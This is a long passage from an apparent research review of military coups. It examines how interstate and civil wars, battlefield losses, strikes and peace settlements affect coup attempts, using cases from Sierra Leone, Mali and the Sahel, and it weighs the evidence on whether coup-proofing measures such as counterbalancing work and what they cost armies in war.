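Powell's results suggest that the first error is more likely for disputes, so the true protective effect could be even larger than the 60% that Arbatli and Arbatli estimate. The second error seems more likely for long wars, because a ruler can start a border clash and end it within days, but he cannot fight for years without arming his officers and trusting them with most of the army. The governments that fight long wars may therefore be those that had least to fear from their officers at the start, which would make the protective effect that Talmadge and Piplani find look larger than it is.

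Researchers have rarely estimated together how the risk of losing office affects war and how war affects that risk. Chiozza and Goemans (2004) pointed out that if leaders go to war to stay in power, then war must also affect how long they stay, yet very few articles on diversionary conflict had done this. They also criticised the common use of country-years as observations. If a president falls in March and his successor starts a war in June, a country-year dataset puts both events in the same observation, even though the leader whose office was in danger did not start the war.

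Researchers can get around this problem by studying disputes that the ruler did not choose. Arbatli and Arbatli used disputes involving a country's allies, according to Plausibly Exogenous' *Military Coup* (2023), a short entry in a newsletter about research designs. An ally's quarrel can draw a country into a confrontation for reasons unrelated to the loyalty of its own officers. If coup attempts also become rarer after these confrontations, the ruler's fears are less likely to explain the decline.

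As with Kim's use of the weather to study growth, the method works only if an ally's disputes affect coup risk solely by drawing the country itself into conflict. But an ally preparing for war may send a friendly ruler money, weapons or advisers to keep him in power, or withdraw troops that had been protecting him. Allies also tend to have the same enemies, so a dispute between an ally and a shared enemy may make officers more cautious even if their own country never gets involved.

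## Why do civil wars bring more coup attempts but fewer successes?

Wars between states seem to make coup attempts rarer, but civil wars make them more common. Attempts during civil wars are less likely to succeed than in peacetime. The main explanation is that war makes soldiers' lives so bad that they try coups they would otherwise consider too risky. Which officers lead the coup may depend on whether they blame the ruler for the war, but the evidence comes from only 40 cases.

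### More attempts, worse odds

In *The Causes and Outcomes of Coup during Civil War*, Bell and Sudduth compared countries fighting rebels with countries at peace, using global data from 1950 to 2011. They estimated that civil war makes a coup attempt about 82% more likely and found that wartime attempts succeed significantly less often. Attempts were more likely when the rebels were strong and when the fighting was close to the capital.

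About a quarter of all coup attempts since 1950 took place during civil wars. Bell and Sudduth removed from their list of civil wars any fighting that Powell and Thyne had identified as a coup, so that a bloody coup would not also be counted as the civil war in which it took place.

A lower success rate does not have to mean fewer successful coups if attempts become more common. Suppose a country at peace has a 5% yearly risk of a coup attempt and half of all attempts succeed, so its yearly risk of a successful coup is 2.5%. A civil war raises the risk of an attempt to 9.1%. Successful coups would then become rarer only if the success rate fell below about 27%.

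### Why soldiers take bigger risks

Bell and Sudduth distinguish soldiers' willingness to attempt a coup from their ability to carry one out, and argue that civil war mainly affects willingness. Soldiers suffer hardship, may die, and don't know whether the government will survive. Strong rebels make all of this worse. Doing nothing becomes less attractive, so soldiers are willing to attempt coups with a lower chance of success.

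The plotter's choice described earlier can show how this works. If *S* is the value of leaving things as they are, the lowest chance of success that a plotter will accept is

(*S* − *C*) / (*B* − *C*)

where *B* is the benefit of success and *C* the payoff of failure.

Suppose that *B* is 100, *C* is −100 and, in peacetime, *S* is zero. The plotter needs at least a 50% chance of success. If war lowers *S* to −40, he needs only 30%. Take 100 conspiracies whose chances of success are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. In peacetime 50 of them go ahead and 75% of those succeed, giving 37 or 38 successful coups. In wartime 70 go ahead and 65% succeed, giving 45 or 46. The success rate has fallen, but the ruler is more likely to be overthrown because some of the extra attempts succeed.

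Other scholars expect war to affect soldiers' ability to stage a coup more than their willingness. Sudduth (2016) reviews several such theories in *Coup-proofing and civil war*. Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni argue that a government threatened by rebels has to build up its army, which may then seize power because it expects to be shrunk after the war. The danger is greatest with an army of intermediate size, because a small army cannot win the civil war and a very large one has little fear of being shrunk, since the government could not do it. Svolik similarly expects coups to be most common where the threat from excluded groups is moderate.

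The lower success rate of wartime coups counts against the view that stronger armies are their main cause because, as Sudduth points out, plotters should then succeed more often. But it does not prove that desperation is the cause. Attempts might also fail more often because the best troops are at the front, or because junior officers with few connections lead more of them.

McMahon and Slantchev raise a different objection. Officers who overthrow a government take over its war, so a serious threat should make power less attractive to them. In the example, if war cut *B* from 100 to 60 and left *S* at zero, a plotter would need a 62.5% chance of success, and there would be fewer attempts than in peacetime. If *S* also fell to −40, he would need only a 37.5% chance. War therefore encourages coups if it makes waiting worse by enough to outweigh the lower value of power. Bell and Sudduth's results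 suggest that this is usually the case in civil wars.

Unlike civil wars, wars between states may not bring more coup attempts; Arbatli and Arbatli found fewer. One possible reason is that a new government can offer rebels a share of power but may have no comparable way to satisfy a foreign invader. The political scientist Michael Desch suggests instead that civilians control their armies better when the main threat is foreign and worse when it is domestic. Sudduth concludes that researchers do not yet know which mechanisms explain the difference between the two kinds of war.

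### Who turns against a losing leader?

The average effect of civil war does not show who carries out the coups. *Who Punishes the Leader?* (Sudduth 2020) divides plotters into coalition insiders, who have access to the ruler's decision-making body and political power, and coalition outsiders, who do not. This distinction resembles the one Albrecht and colleagues draw between elite and combat officers, but also covers civilians. Most outsiders are middle-ranking or junior officers.

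She argues that the leader's responsibility for the war determines which group is more dangerous. Leaders are culpable if they were in power when the war began or had political ties to those who were. A president counts as culpable even if rebels attacked first, because he failed to prevent the war.

When a culpable leader's war goes badly, outsiders have strong reasons to remove him. They do the fighting, so they are the ones who die because of his mistakes. They also expect him to keep fighting, because settling would mean admitting he had failed, while a longer war gives him a chance of victory. Outsiders had no part in the decisions that led to the war, so they can make peace without being blamed for starting it.

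Insiders, by contrast, helped to govern when the war began. An interior minister who replaces a culpable president becomes culpable himself and may face punishment from the army, the rebels or an international court. Sudduth therefore expects insiders to leave a culpable leader in place while the war is going badly.

A nonculpable leader can end a losing war more safely because he did not start it. But a settlement usually gives rebels posts in the government and the army. Of 38 negotiated settlements of civil wars between 1945 and 1998, 37 included some form of power-sharing. People who already hold those posts have the most to lose and are better placed to organise a coup. Sudduth therefore expects insiders to overthrow nonculpable leaders over the terms of peace.

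Sierra Leone had both kinds of coup in the same war. In March 1991 the Revolutionary United Front (RUF) invaded and quickly took large areas in the east and south. The army lacked weapons, communications equipment and transport, and President Joseph Momoh's government did not pay or train soldiers properly. In April 1992 Captain Valentine Strasser and other junior officers, who had seen these conditions at the front, overthrew Momoh. Momoh was culpable because he had been in power when the war began, and Strasser was an outsider.

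Strasser had no ties to Momoh's government, so he was not culpable. He could not defeat the RUF either, and he began moving towards peace talks. In January 1996 his deputy, Brigadier General Julius Maada Bio, removed him with the support of senior members of the junta. They disagreed with Strasser about the peace process, including whether talks with the RUF or elections should come first. Bio did not object to negotiating with the rebels and restarted the talks as soon as he took power.

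The country's next coup fits the theory less well. Junior soldiers overthrew the elected president, Ahmad Tejan Kabbah, in May 1997, and Sudduth classes this as an outsider coup. Kabbah had taken office five years into the war and apparently had no political ties to Momoh's government, so under her theory insiders should have been the main danger to him.

### Testing the theory

Sudduth tested these ideas on 311 leaders in 79 countries who held power during a civil war between 1989 and 2015. Her data have one entry per leader for each month of war. Coup attempts were rare even among these leaders. She found 20 by insiders and 20 by outsiders, so at least 271 leaders faced none.

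She measured how badly a war was going by the number of government soldiers killed in the previous 12 months. A leader can fight several rebel groups at once and be culpable for only some of these conflicts, so she counted losses in those conflicts separately from losses in the others. She then estimated how each count was related to insider and outsider coups, controlling for the strength of the rebels, income, regime type, soldiers' pay and other conditions.

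The results fitted her theory. As government deaths rose, outsider coups became more likely in conflicts for which the leader was culpable, and insider coups became more likely in conflicts for which he was not. The table compares a month at the 25th percentile of government deaths (a quarter of months had fewer) with a month at the 75th.

| Type of coup | Leader | Months studied | Monthly risk, low deaths | Monthly risk, high deaths | Increase |
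|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Culpable | All wartime months | 0.06% | 0.09% | 56% |
| Insider | Nonculpable | Months with peace talks | 0.4% | 1.6% | 263% |

Sudduth calculated the percentage increases before rounding the risks. If the risks stayed constant for a year, the risk over that year would rise from about 0.7% to 1.1% in the first row and from about 4.7% to 17.6% in the second. The rows come from different samples, so they do not show that insiders are more dangerous than outsiders overall.

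### What forty coups can show

Sudduth counted deaths before the month of the coup and analyzed the two kinds of plotter separately, which makes her results more credible. But there were only 20 coups of each type, so the size of the effects is very uncertain.

The main models include 12 explanatory variables, so there are fewer than two coups of each type per variable. The models omit each leader's first year in office because Sudduth wanted to count only deaths that occurred while that leader was in office. After this and other exclusions, they cover 6,158 of about 10,800 leader-months, and she does not say in the article how many of the 40 coups remain. Only 1,544 months had peace talks.

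Her estimates are imprecise. Based on their standard errors, which measure how much an estimate could vary by chance, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 120% for outsider coups (estimated at 56%) and from about 2% to 1,200% for insider coups (estimated at 263%).

Two significant results are not enough to support the theory, because it also predicts that the same losses will have different effects depending on whether the leader is culpable. For outsider coups, the estimated coefficient on government deaths is 0.233 for culpable leaders and 0.157 for nonculpable ones. Only the first is statistically significant, but they differ by just 0.076, with a standard error of about 0.14 if the two estimates are independent. For insider coups, the coefficients are 0.159 for culpable leaders and 0.372 for nonculpable ones, a difference of 0.213 with a standard error of about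 0.25. Chance could easily produce either difference. The evidence that battlefield losses make coups more likely is therefore stronger than the evidence that culpability determines who carries them out.

A single coup can also strongly influence the results in such a small sample. In December 1989 senior officers in the Philippines tried to overthrow President Corazon Aquino, partly because they thought she was too conciliatory towards insurgents. She was not culpable for the war, and Sudduth counts this as an insider coup. Government deaths at the time were about 130 a month, three standard deviations above the average on Sudduth's logarithmic scale. If the officers had been outsiders, the case would have counted against Sudduth's theory instead of for it.

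Sudduth's results held when she changed the measure of losses, used different thresholds for what counts as a war, and controlled for how leaders had come to power. These checks make it less likely that one arbitrary choice produced the findings. But they do little to address the small number of coups in the data, because most of the checks rely on the same coups.

Bell and Sudduth found that strong rebels make coups more likely and attributed this to the suffering of soldiers as well as officers. A control variable in Sudduth's later study complicates this explanation, because stronger rebels were associated with more insider coups but fewer outsider coups. The later models also control for government deaths, so the result compares wars in which the army is losing similar numbers of men. Insiders may act when they fear that the rebels will take the capital, while junior officers may respond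 mainly to casualties. This would explain both results, but neither study tests it directly.

### Strikes behind the front

Soldiers may also judge a war by events in the cities. Gläßel, González and Scharpf (2020), in *Grist to the mill of subversion*, argue that strikes are especially dangerous to a government fighting an insurgency, because they turn both officers and business owners against the government.

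Many armies teach their officers that insurgents win by gaining civilian support. Officers may therefore see a strike or a peaceful demonstration as a sign that the rebels are winning, even if the rebels had no part in it. Business owners worry more about lost profits and concessions to workers, so a strike gives them a reason to support officers who promise to end it. A demonstration usually costs them much less. Gläßel and colleagues expect guerrilla attacks to have little effect, because officers often see them as the acts of a weakened enemy and know how to respond.

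They tested this on 146 counterinsurgencies between 1950 and 2005, covering 1,056 country-years. Strikes were associated with more coup attempts, but demonstrations and riots were not. The results for guerrilla attacks were mostly statistically insignificant, although two versions of the model gave weak evidence of an effect. In a dictatorship with a poorly funded army, an increase from no strikes to five in a year raised the estimated risk of a coup attempt from 6.7% to 46.2%, though the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 81%. By the same estimates, a single strike would raise the risk to about 11%.

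Gläßel and colleagues measured strikes and coups in the same year, so some strikes could have been protests against a coup. They checked this with more precise dates for 1990 to 2017 and found that strikes became more common in the ten weeks before coup attempts and were rare afterwards, while demonstrations often followed attempts. Coups are therefore unlikely to have caused most of the strikes, but the same political crisis could still have caused both the strikes and the coup attempts.

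They also compared Argentina in the 1970s with Venezuela in the 1960s. Both countries faced communist insurgents and had armies with a history of coups. In Argentina, strikes spread from 1975, and officers and business leaders began meeting regularly to discuss the programme of a future government. The armed forces took power on 24 March 1976. Venezuela's insurgents never won over the workers. Loyal troops put down some revolts there between 1959 and 1962, and after that the country's officers made no concerted attempt to take power.

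The comparison shows how an alliance between officers and business can form, but the two countries differed in more than strikes. Venezuela's government improved conditions for its soldiers, which could have prevented a coup even if workers had gone on strike. Argentina's economy was much weaker, with very high inflation.

The weak result for guerrilla attacks doesn't necessarily contradict Sudduth's finding about government deaths, because a year with many small attacks can kill fewer soldiers than a year with one major defeat. Gläßel and colleagues also combined insider and outsider coups, whose causes may differ. A study that included strikes, attacks and soldiers' deaths together could show whether officers respond more to events at the front or in the cities.

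### Coups after a peace settlement

White (2020) argues in *The Perils of Peace* that peace agreements in civil wars increase the risk of a coup. According to Civil War Paths' *Power-sharing and the risks of coups in post-conflict settings*, he found that the risk doubles in the year after the parties sign.

Soldiers can lose their jobs, budgets and influence in a peace settlement. Many agreements bring former rebels into the army, where they may compete with government officers for positions. De Bruin, who studied Burundi and Guinea-Bissau, argues that power-sharing can raise coup risk by making existing elites fear a loss of status, according to Hamilton College.

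Sierra Leone's coup of May 1997 came six months after the government signed an agreement with the RUF, and it derailed further negotiations. The coup fits Sudduth's theory poorly, but it fits White's finding because junior soldiers can also lose out in a settlement. In France in 1961, generals tried to overthrow President Charles de Gaulle because they saw his negotiations with Algerian insurgents as a betrayal of the army's sacrifices.

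An army that objects to a settlement can resist it in ways besides a coup. Nepal's 2006 peace agreement called for Maoist rebels to join the armed forces, and the army's chief of staff said publicly that he would not take them. When that failed, according to Civil War Paths, the army tried to recruit more soldiers who were not Maoists.

The effect of a power-sharing agreement on coup risk is hard to separate from the conditions that led to the agreement. Governments usually share power with rebels because they could not defeat them, and an army that has failed to win may be resentful with or without an agreement. Comparing these countries with countries at peace would therefore exaggerate the agreement's effect. A more informative comparison would be with countries where a similar war ended without an agreement, but there are fewer of them.

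### Regional rebellions and military rule

Civil wars can also bring armies into politics for decades. In *War Makes the Regime*, Eibl, Hertog and Slater (2019) examined regional rebellions around the world and found that they make military involvement in government more likely. Scholars first developed this argument to explain authoritarian rule in Southeast Asia. In Burma, for example, the army fought ethnic rebellions from soon after independence and took full control of the government in a coup in 1962.

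This finding is about who governs, so it does not show that every regional rebellion raises the yearly risk of a coup attempt. An army can gain power through a coup, but also through appointments and control of the areas where it fights. Once the army is in government, the risk of a coup may persist, since military governments are more prone to coups. A rebellion could therefore trigger a coup through its immediate losses, and also make coups more likely in the long run by giving the army a political role.

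### Mali in 2012

Mali's coup of March 2012 shows how battlefield losses can lead to a coup that nobody had planned in detail. Tuareg separatists, strengthened by fighters and weapons from Libya, began a rebellion in the north in January. They killed dozens of soldiers at Aguelhok that month after the garrison ran out of ammunition. In February soldiers' families protested in the capital, Bamako, over the army's losses and lack of equipment.

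President Amadou Touré rejected claims that he was not giving the army enough resources. On 21 March, soldiers mutinied at the Kati base near Bamako. Powell (2017) describes the coup as arising spontaneously while the government was trying to contain the mutiny. The soldiers attacked the presidential palace and overthrew Touré, and Captain Amadou Sanogo became their leader.

The case fits Sudduth's theory well. Touré, president since 2002, was in office when the rebellion began, so he was culpable for it. The army was losing badly. Sanogo was a junior officer with no place in the government, and Sudduth classes the coup he led as an outsider one.

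Mali's 2012 coup also fits Bell and Sudduth's account of soldiers who take risks because their situation has become intolerable. But it shows a limit of models in which plotters calculate their chances. The soldiers at Kati began by protesting about the war, and they may have decided to take power only when they saw how weakly the government defended itself. A presidential election was also due five weeks later, in April, and Touré was not a candidate, so officers who only wanted a new leader could have waited.

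The rebels captured the three main northern cities, Kidal, Gao and Timbuktu, within two weeks of the coup. Powell observes that many commentators then blamed the coup for the army's failures and treated the soldiers' complaints as an excuse. He points out that the army had been losing before March and had already questioned the government's commitment to the war. Those earlier losses help explain why the soldiers acted. The northern cities fell only after the coup, probably partly because of the chaos it caused.

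Powell also notes that many leaders stay in power for years while civil war continues in part of their country. Touré had stayed in power through earlier Tuareg rebellions in Mali. Losses were an important cause of the 2012 coup, but their suddenness and the soldiers' belief that the government had abandoned them may have mattered as much as the number of dead.

### Do the recent Sahel coups fit?

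Sudduth's data end in 2015, so later coups in the Sahel, the dry region south of the Sahara, offer a small test of her theory on new cases. Events before each coup are more informative than the plotters' own explanations. The juntas that took power in Mali in 2020, Burkina Faso in January and September 2022, and Niger in 2023 all cited insecurity, but they had reason to do so whatever their motive, because fighting jihadists is a more popular cause than protecting one's own position.

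| Coup | Was the leader culpable? | Who led it? | The war beforehand | Fit with Sudduth's theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mali, August 2020 | For some conflicts | Colonels outside the government | Heavy losses in late 2019 | Partial |
| Burkina Faso, January 2022 | Yes | A lieutenant colonel outside the government | A major defeat ten weeks earlier | Good |
| Burkina Faso, September 2022 | Apparently not | A captain who had supported the junta | A deadly ambush four days earlier | Poor |
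| Niger, July 2023 | Yes | The head of the presidential guard | Less violence than in the previous six months | Poor |

In Mali, jihadists killed more than 70 soldiers in two attacks in the autumn of 2019. President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta had taken office in 2013, after the war began, but new armed groups had emerged during his presidency, so under Sudduth's rules he would be culpable for some conflicts and not others. The coup came about nine months after the second attack. Huge crowds had been demanding Keïta's resignation since June 2020 over corruption and a disputed election as well as the war. The losses may have turned officers against him, but the protests explain the timing better.

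The January 2022 coup in Burkina Faso is the clearest match. The insurgency had grown under President Roch Marc Christian Kaboré. In November 2021 jihadists killed about 50 military police at Inata, in the north, after the men had reported that they were running out of food. Protesters and soldiers blamed the government. Lieutenant Colonel Paul-Henri Damiba, who commanded troops but held no political office, took power in January. As in Sierra Leone in 1992, badly supplied forces had suffered a defeat under a president they could hold responsible.

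Damiba's fall that September is harder to explain. He had overthrown the government responsible for the war, so he was apparently not culpable, and Sudduth's theory would predict a dispute among insiders over peace terms. Instead, Captain Ibrahim Traoré accused him of failing to improve security, days after an ambush on a supply convoy at Gaskindé. Traoré had supported Damiba's takeover but was not one of the country's main decision-makers, so researchers could reasonably disagree about whether he was an insider. Sudduth's models exclude a leader's first year in office, so they would leave out this coup, which came after only eight months. If officers quickly lose patience with a junta that promised to win a war, this exclusion understates the risk of a coup.

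In Niger, the evidence points to a personal motive for the 2023 coup more than to setbacks in the war. President Mohamed Bazoum had been interior minister in the previous government, under which the insurgency spread, so he would count as culpable. But recorded political violence had fallen in the first half of 2023. General Abdourahamane Tchiani reportedly expected Bazoum to dismiss him, and as commander of the presidential guard he controlled the troops closest to the president.

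Niger's army had suffered far worse losses years before the 2023 coup. Jihadists killed 71 soldiers at Inates in December 2019 and 89 at Chinégodar the following month. The next known coup attempt came more than a year later, in March 2021, and failed. Heavy losses were therefore not enough to bring about a coup within months, and the 2023 coup happened without rising losses.

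## Do measures against coups work, and what do they cost in war?

The general who overthrew Niger's president in 2023 commanded the presidential guard, a force meant to protect the president from other soldiers. Examples like this cannot show whether coup-proofing works, because the plots that a guard deters leave no record. Statistical studies give some evidence that rival armed forces make coups less likely, but disagree about whether they prevent attempts or mainly cause attempts to fail. Coup-proofing also tends to make armies fight worse, so a ruler who protects himself from his officers may become more likely to lose a war or face a rebellion.

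### How the measures work in theory

The simplest precaution is to have almost no army. The United States cut the Continental Army to 700 men within six months of the end of the Revolutionary War, and soon after to 80 privates and a few officers to guard military stores, according to Powell's dissertation, *Coups and Conflict* (2012). Most rulers need a larger army, so they try to make it less able or less willing to carry out a coup, or both.

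Counterbalancing mainly reduces soldiers' ability to stage a coup. The ruler divides the army into rival commands, or sets up a presidential guard, militia or gendarmerie (a military police force) with its own chain of command. Plotters must then recruit from organisations that distrust one another, or act without knowing whether the other forces will fight them. Some rulers also forbid branches to train together or communicate directly.

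Rulers can also appoint officers from their own family, party or ethnic group, who expect to lose their positions if the ruler falls. Siaka Stevens, who governed Sierra Leone for 17 years, preferred Limba and Temne soldiers and purged anyone whose loyalty he doubted. Rotation moves commanders to new posts before they can build a personal following among their troops. Purging suspect officers leaves fewer people willing to plot, and those who remain have fewer allies.

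Good salaries, housing and equipment make officers less willing to stage a coup, because they have less to gain from it and more to lose if it fails. Zambia's president Kenneth Kaunda, for example, subsidised his soldiers' beer. But money can also buy weapons and training that make a coup easier. Sudduth therefore reserves the term "coup-proofing" for measures that reduce the army's ability to stage one, while Powell includes payments.

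Rulers change how they guard against coups as their fears change. After Mobutu Sese Seko seized power in Congo (later Zaire) in 1965, he modernised the army and sent hundreds of officers to Western military schools. He later came to fear this army and relied instead on a presidential division and other separate forces, which had better training and resources than the regular soldiers.

### Why the rulers in most danger have the most guards

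Rulers who feel safe have little reason to divide their armies. Belkin and Schofer found that regimes at higher risk of a coup had more rival armed organisations, and later work by the political scientists Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt found more such organisations in autocracies than in democracies. Sudduth describes a wartime comparison that fits this pattern. Saddam Hussein feared a coup during Iraq's war with Iran in the 1980s, so he purged officers, moved commanders often and created paramilitary forces. North Vietnam's leaders had little fear of their army during their war with the United States and relaxed their political controls over it.

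This pattern can make an effective measure look harmful. Suppose 100 rulers would face a 10% yearly risk of a coup attempt without counterbalancing, and another 100 would face a 1% risk. Counterbalancing cuts any ruler's risk by 40%. Eighty of the endangered rulers adopt it, but only ten of the safer ones do. The average risk is then 5.4% for rulers who counterbalance and 2.6% for those who don't, so counterbalancing appears to double the risk.

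Controlling for income, regime type and past coups removes only part of this distortion, because a ruler may have heard of a plot that no researcher knows about. Comparing each country only with itself over time does not solve the problem either, since a ruler is likely to enlarge his guard in the years when he feels most threatened.

### Does counterbalancing prevent attempts or make them fail?

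Because of selection effects, the success rate of recorded attempts is a poor guide to how well a guard works. Powell (2012), in *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, addressed this with a selection model, which estimates two equations together on global data from 1961 to 2000. In simplified form, an attempt occurs if

*a* + *bx* + *u* > 0

and an attempt succeeds if

*c* + *dx* + *v* > 0

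where *x* is a measured condition, such as the size of the rival forces, and *u* and *v* stand for everything the researcher has not measured. If officers in some countries trust one another unusually well, they may be both more likely to attempt a coup and more likely to win, so *u* and *v* will rise together. The model estimates how closely they are related and adjusts the results for success accordingly. The adjustment relies on assumptions about how *u* and *v* vary, which nobody can check directly.

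Powell concluded that counterbalancing and spending on the army both deter coups, and that the army's characteristics matter far more than economic conditions. He suggests in his dissertation that the economy matters mainly because it supplies the money for coup-proofing. If so, controlling for military spending hides part of the economy's effect, so his result does not rule out the link between recessions and coups.

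His result for counterbalancing depends on the measure, however. Sudduth reports that he found fewer attempts and fewer successes where paramilitary forces were large compared with the regular army, but no effect from the effective number of military organisations. Pilster and Böhmelt developed the second measure, which weights each ground force by its size:

effective number = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …)

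Each *s* is one organisation's share of all the soldiers. Two equally large forces give an effective number of 2, and three give 3. An army with 80% of the soldiers and a guard with 20% give 1 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 1.5. An army with 20% and a guard with 80% give the same number, although the ruler is probably much better protected from the army in the second case. The ratio of paramilitary to regular soldiers is 0.25 in the first case and 4 in the second. This difference may be why Powell found an effect with one measure and not with the other.

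Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, offer another explanation. They argue that dividing the forces lowers coup risk only up to about two equally strong organisations, after which the risk may rise again. One possible reason is that two matched forces can block each other, but when there are many small forces, each may leave resistance to the others. Fitting a straight line to the data would miss this pattern. If the yearly risk were 6% with one organisation, 3% with two and 6% with three, the best-fitting line would be flat.

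They found strong support for this U-shape in data on coup attempts from 1975 to 1999, but not in data on whether attempts succeeded. De Bruin, however, concluded that attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance their militaries, mainly because some soldiers have a reason to resist the coup, and less because plotters have trouble coordinating. Her article used new data on security forces in many countries and 16 case studies, according to Hamilton College's *De Bruin Publishes on Preventing Coups d’état*.

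De Bruin's later book adds detailed histories of Kenya under Daniel arap Moi, Morocco under King Hassan II and Panama under Manuel Noriega. Counterbalancing affected the outcome of a coup in all three, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*. These cases make her explanation more convincing than a correlation alone would, because they let her trace what soldiers did during an attempt. They provide less evidence about deterrence, since a deterred coup leaves no events to trace.

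Creating a new force can also provoke the coup it was meant to prevent. Regular officers learn that the ruler distrusts them and that the new force will soon compete with them for money and weapons, so they have a reason to act before it is ready. De Bruin found that coup attempts became more likely in the year after a ruler created such a force. In Ghana, the officers who overthrew Kwame Nkrumah in February 1966 resented, among other things, the guard regiment he favoured.

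An established guard and a new one may therefore have opposite effects on coup attempts, and a study that combines them could find no effect. Timing may also matter. Kyzym (2025), in *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, asks how dictators divide their forces despite the danger of retaliation, and examines what they do after a failed coup. Retaliation is harder then because the ruler has arrested or killed the leading plotters. But if rulers tend to enlarge their guards after failed coups, fewer coups in later years may be partly due to the loss of those plotters.

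### Money and purges

Military spending can reduce the number of coup attempts without making the ruler safer. Suppose higher spending cuts the yearly risk of an attempt from 6% to 4%, but better equipment raises the success rate from 50% to 75%. The yearly risk of a successful coup would still be 3%. Powell expected spending to have both effects, and Sudduth cites his work and an earlier study as evidence that successful coups are more likely where military funding is higher.

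That evidence does not prove that the money caused the successes. Armies with a history of seizing power can demand large budgets, and rulers who fear them may agree. If money strengthens plotters, cutting the budget should eventually make a ruler safer. But if the budget keeps the army loyal, a cut may cause a coup at once, as it helped to do in Togo in 1963.

Payments also create expectations among officers. Sudduth describes an argument by the political scientist Milan Svolik that officers in an autocracy cannot see clearly what the ruler plans to do. They may wrongly conclude that he is about to break a promise of money or influence, and stage a coup to stop him even though he has kept all his promises.

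The evidence on purges is mixed. Philip Roessler found that rulers in sub-Saharan Africa who removed rival elites and their ethnic groups from government faced fewer coup attempts. Gassebner and colleagues found more coup attempts in years with purges, though some of those purges may have been responses to coups. Roessler's result is easier to interpret as an effect of exclusion, but it is only indirect evidence about purges of the army because he measured which ethnic groups held political power.

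Better data on military purges may be impossible to collect. Powell (2014), in *Trading coups for civil war*, points out that governments and even commanders have reasons to hide who serves in their forces. President Milton Obote of Uganda complained that he did not know the size or composition of the army commanded by Idi Amin, who overthrew him in 1971.

### What divided armies lose in battle

Most measures that make a coup harder to organise also make it harder to coordinate forces in battle. An attack may need infantry, artillery and aircraft to act together, which is difficult if the ruler has kept their commanders apart. Officers chosen for loyalty may lack skill, and officers who are frequently moved between posts may not get to know their troops. Money spent on a guard to protect the ruler leaves less for the army, though the ruler can also send the guard to fight.

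Libya's war with Chad in the 1980s is a standard example of how measures against coups can weaken an army in war. Muammar Gaddafi moved and purged his commanders without warning and did not let the army form permanent division-level commands, so officers had to improvise them in the field. Libya had far more advanced weapons than Chad but still suffered a crushing defeat. Zaire had similar problems during the conflicts in its Shaba province, where its air force accidentally bombed its own soldiers.

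Military spending may add little fighting power. Powell cites an estimate that personnel allowances took 68% of Zimbabwe's military budget and that most of the army's vehicles did not work. A researcher who measured such an army's strength by its budget would overestimate it.

Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, tested whether these examples reflect a general pattern. They compared the two sides in each military engagement. The more the attacker had coup-proofed its forces relative to the defender, the more soldiers it lost for each enemy soldier it killed. This ratio is useful because it measures performance in combat, whereas a state whose army fights badly can still win a war through numbers or allies.

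Researchers studying whole wars often used recent coups as a sign of bad relations between rulers and their armies. This measure gave the United States and Iraq the same score when they fought in 1991, and the same problem arises with France and Syria. Narang and Talmadge therefore built a new dataset for *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* (2018) that covers both coups and subtler signs of how rulers and armies dealt with each other.

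One study found that states were substantially less likely to win wars against other states if they had coup-proofed their forces or if the army had a large role inside the country. The result held after controlling for regime type and material strength, which was necessary because coup-proofed states are often poor autocracies that might lose for other reasons.

Narang and Talmadge call their evidence strong but "initial", and some caution is justified because wars between states are rare and rulers partly choose which ones to fight. Powell found that vulnerable regimes with stronger coup-proofing were less likely to start disputes. If their rulers fight mainly when stronger enemies attack them, they will lose more often even if coup-proofing has done no damage. The comparison will instead understate the damage if they fight only when they expect to win easily. The finding on battlefield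 losses makes it less likely that stronger enemies explain the whole pattern.

Changes within one army also help show how coup-proofing affects performance in war. In 1986 Iran captured the Iraqi port of Faw, and Saddam then loosened some of his controls, expanded the Republican Guard and let competent officers train it for large operations. Iraq retook Faw in April 1988 in less than two days. Iraq also had more equipment by then, used chemical weapons and faced an exhausted enemy, so better command was only one cause of its recovery. The episode shows that a ruler can relax coup-proofing when he comes to fear defeat more than he fears his officers.

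The harm that measures against coups do to an army may also vary within a country. *Capital gains*, published in Conflict Management and Peace Science in May 2026, examines how well government troops fight at different distances from the capital. Troops are generally less effective farther away, and the paper argues that counterbalancing changes the size of this disadvantage. If that is right, a single estimate for a whole army could mislead, because the same measures might weaken a garrison on a remote border and troops defending the capital by different amounts.

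### Trading coups for rebellion

A divided army may be too weak to deter or defeat rebels. Purges can also give rebels trained recruits. In Burma, for example, the British colonial army armed and trained many Karen soldiers, who lost their places after independence. Powell argues that their training made the Karen much more formidable than other groups when they rebelled.

*Trading coups for civil war* tests this on 49 African states from 1970 to 2000 (1,104 country-years). The outcome is the start of an internal conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year. Powell measured coup-proofing by the effective number of military organisations. He controlled for income, population, mountains, oil, democracy and several other conditions, as well as for coup attempts in the same year, to limit the distortion from bloody coups.

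More divided forces went with more conflict. With the other conditions at their median values, the estimates were:

| Effective number of organisations | Yearly probability that a conflict begins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 3.2% |
| 4 | 5.9% |

Each additional organisation multiplies the odds by about 1.7, but this figure is uncertain. Powell calculated its margin of error in seven ways. In three of them, the result was significant only at the lenient 10% level, which allows a one-in-ten chance of finding an effect when there is none. With the widest margin, the true effect could plausibly range from nothing to a tripling of the odds.

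Causation could also run the other way. A government that expects a rebellion may create a militia to fight it, so the number of forces would rise before the conflict starts. Alternatively, an unpopular government may divide its forces because it fears its officers, and also face rebellion from its citizens, even if neither causes the other. Powell's controls for democracy and ethnic divisions only partly address these problems.

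If both Powell's estimates and Böhmelt and Pilster's U-shape are right, going from one military organisation to two lowers the risk of a coup attempt and adds only 0.7 percentage points to the yearly risk of conflict. Going from two to four would add another 4.1 points and may also raise the risk of an attempt. Few rulers can have good reason to go that far, unless their own fears or quarrels among their supporters drive them to it.

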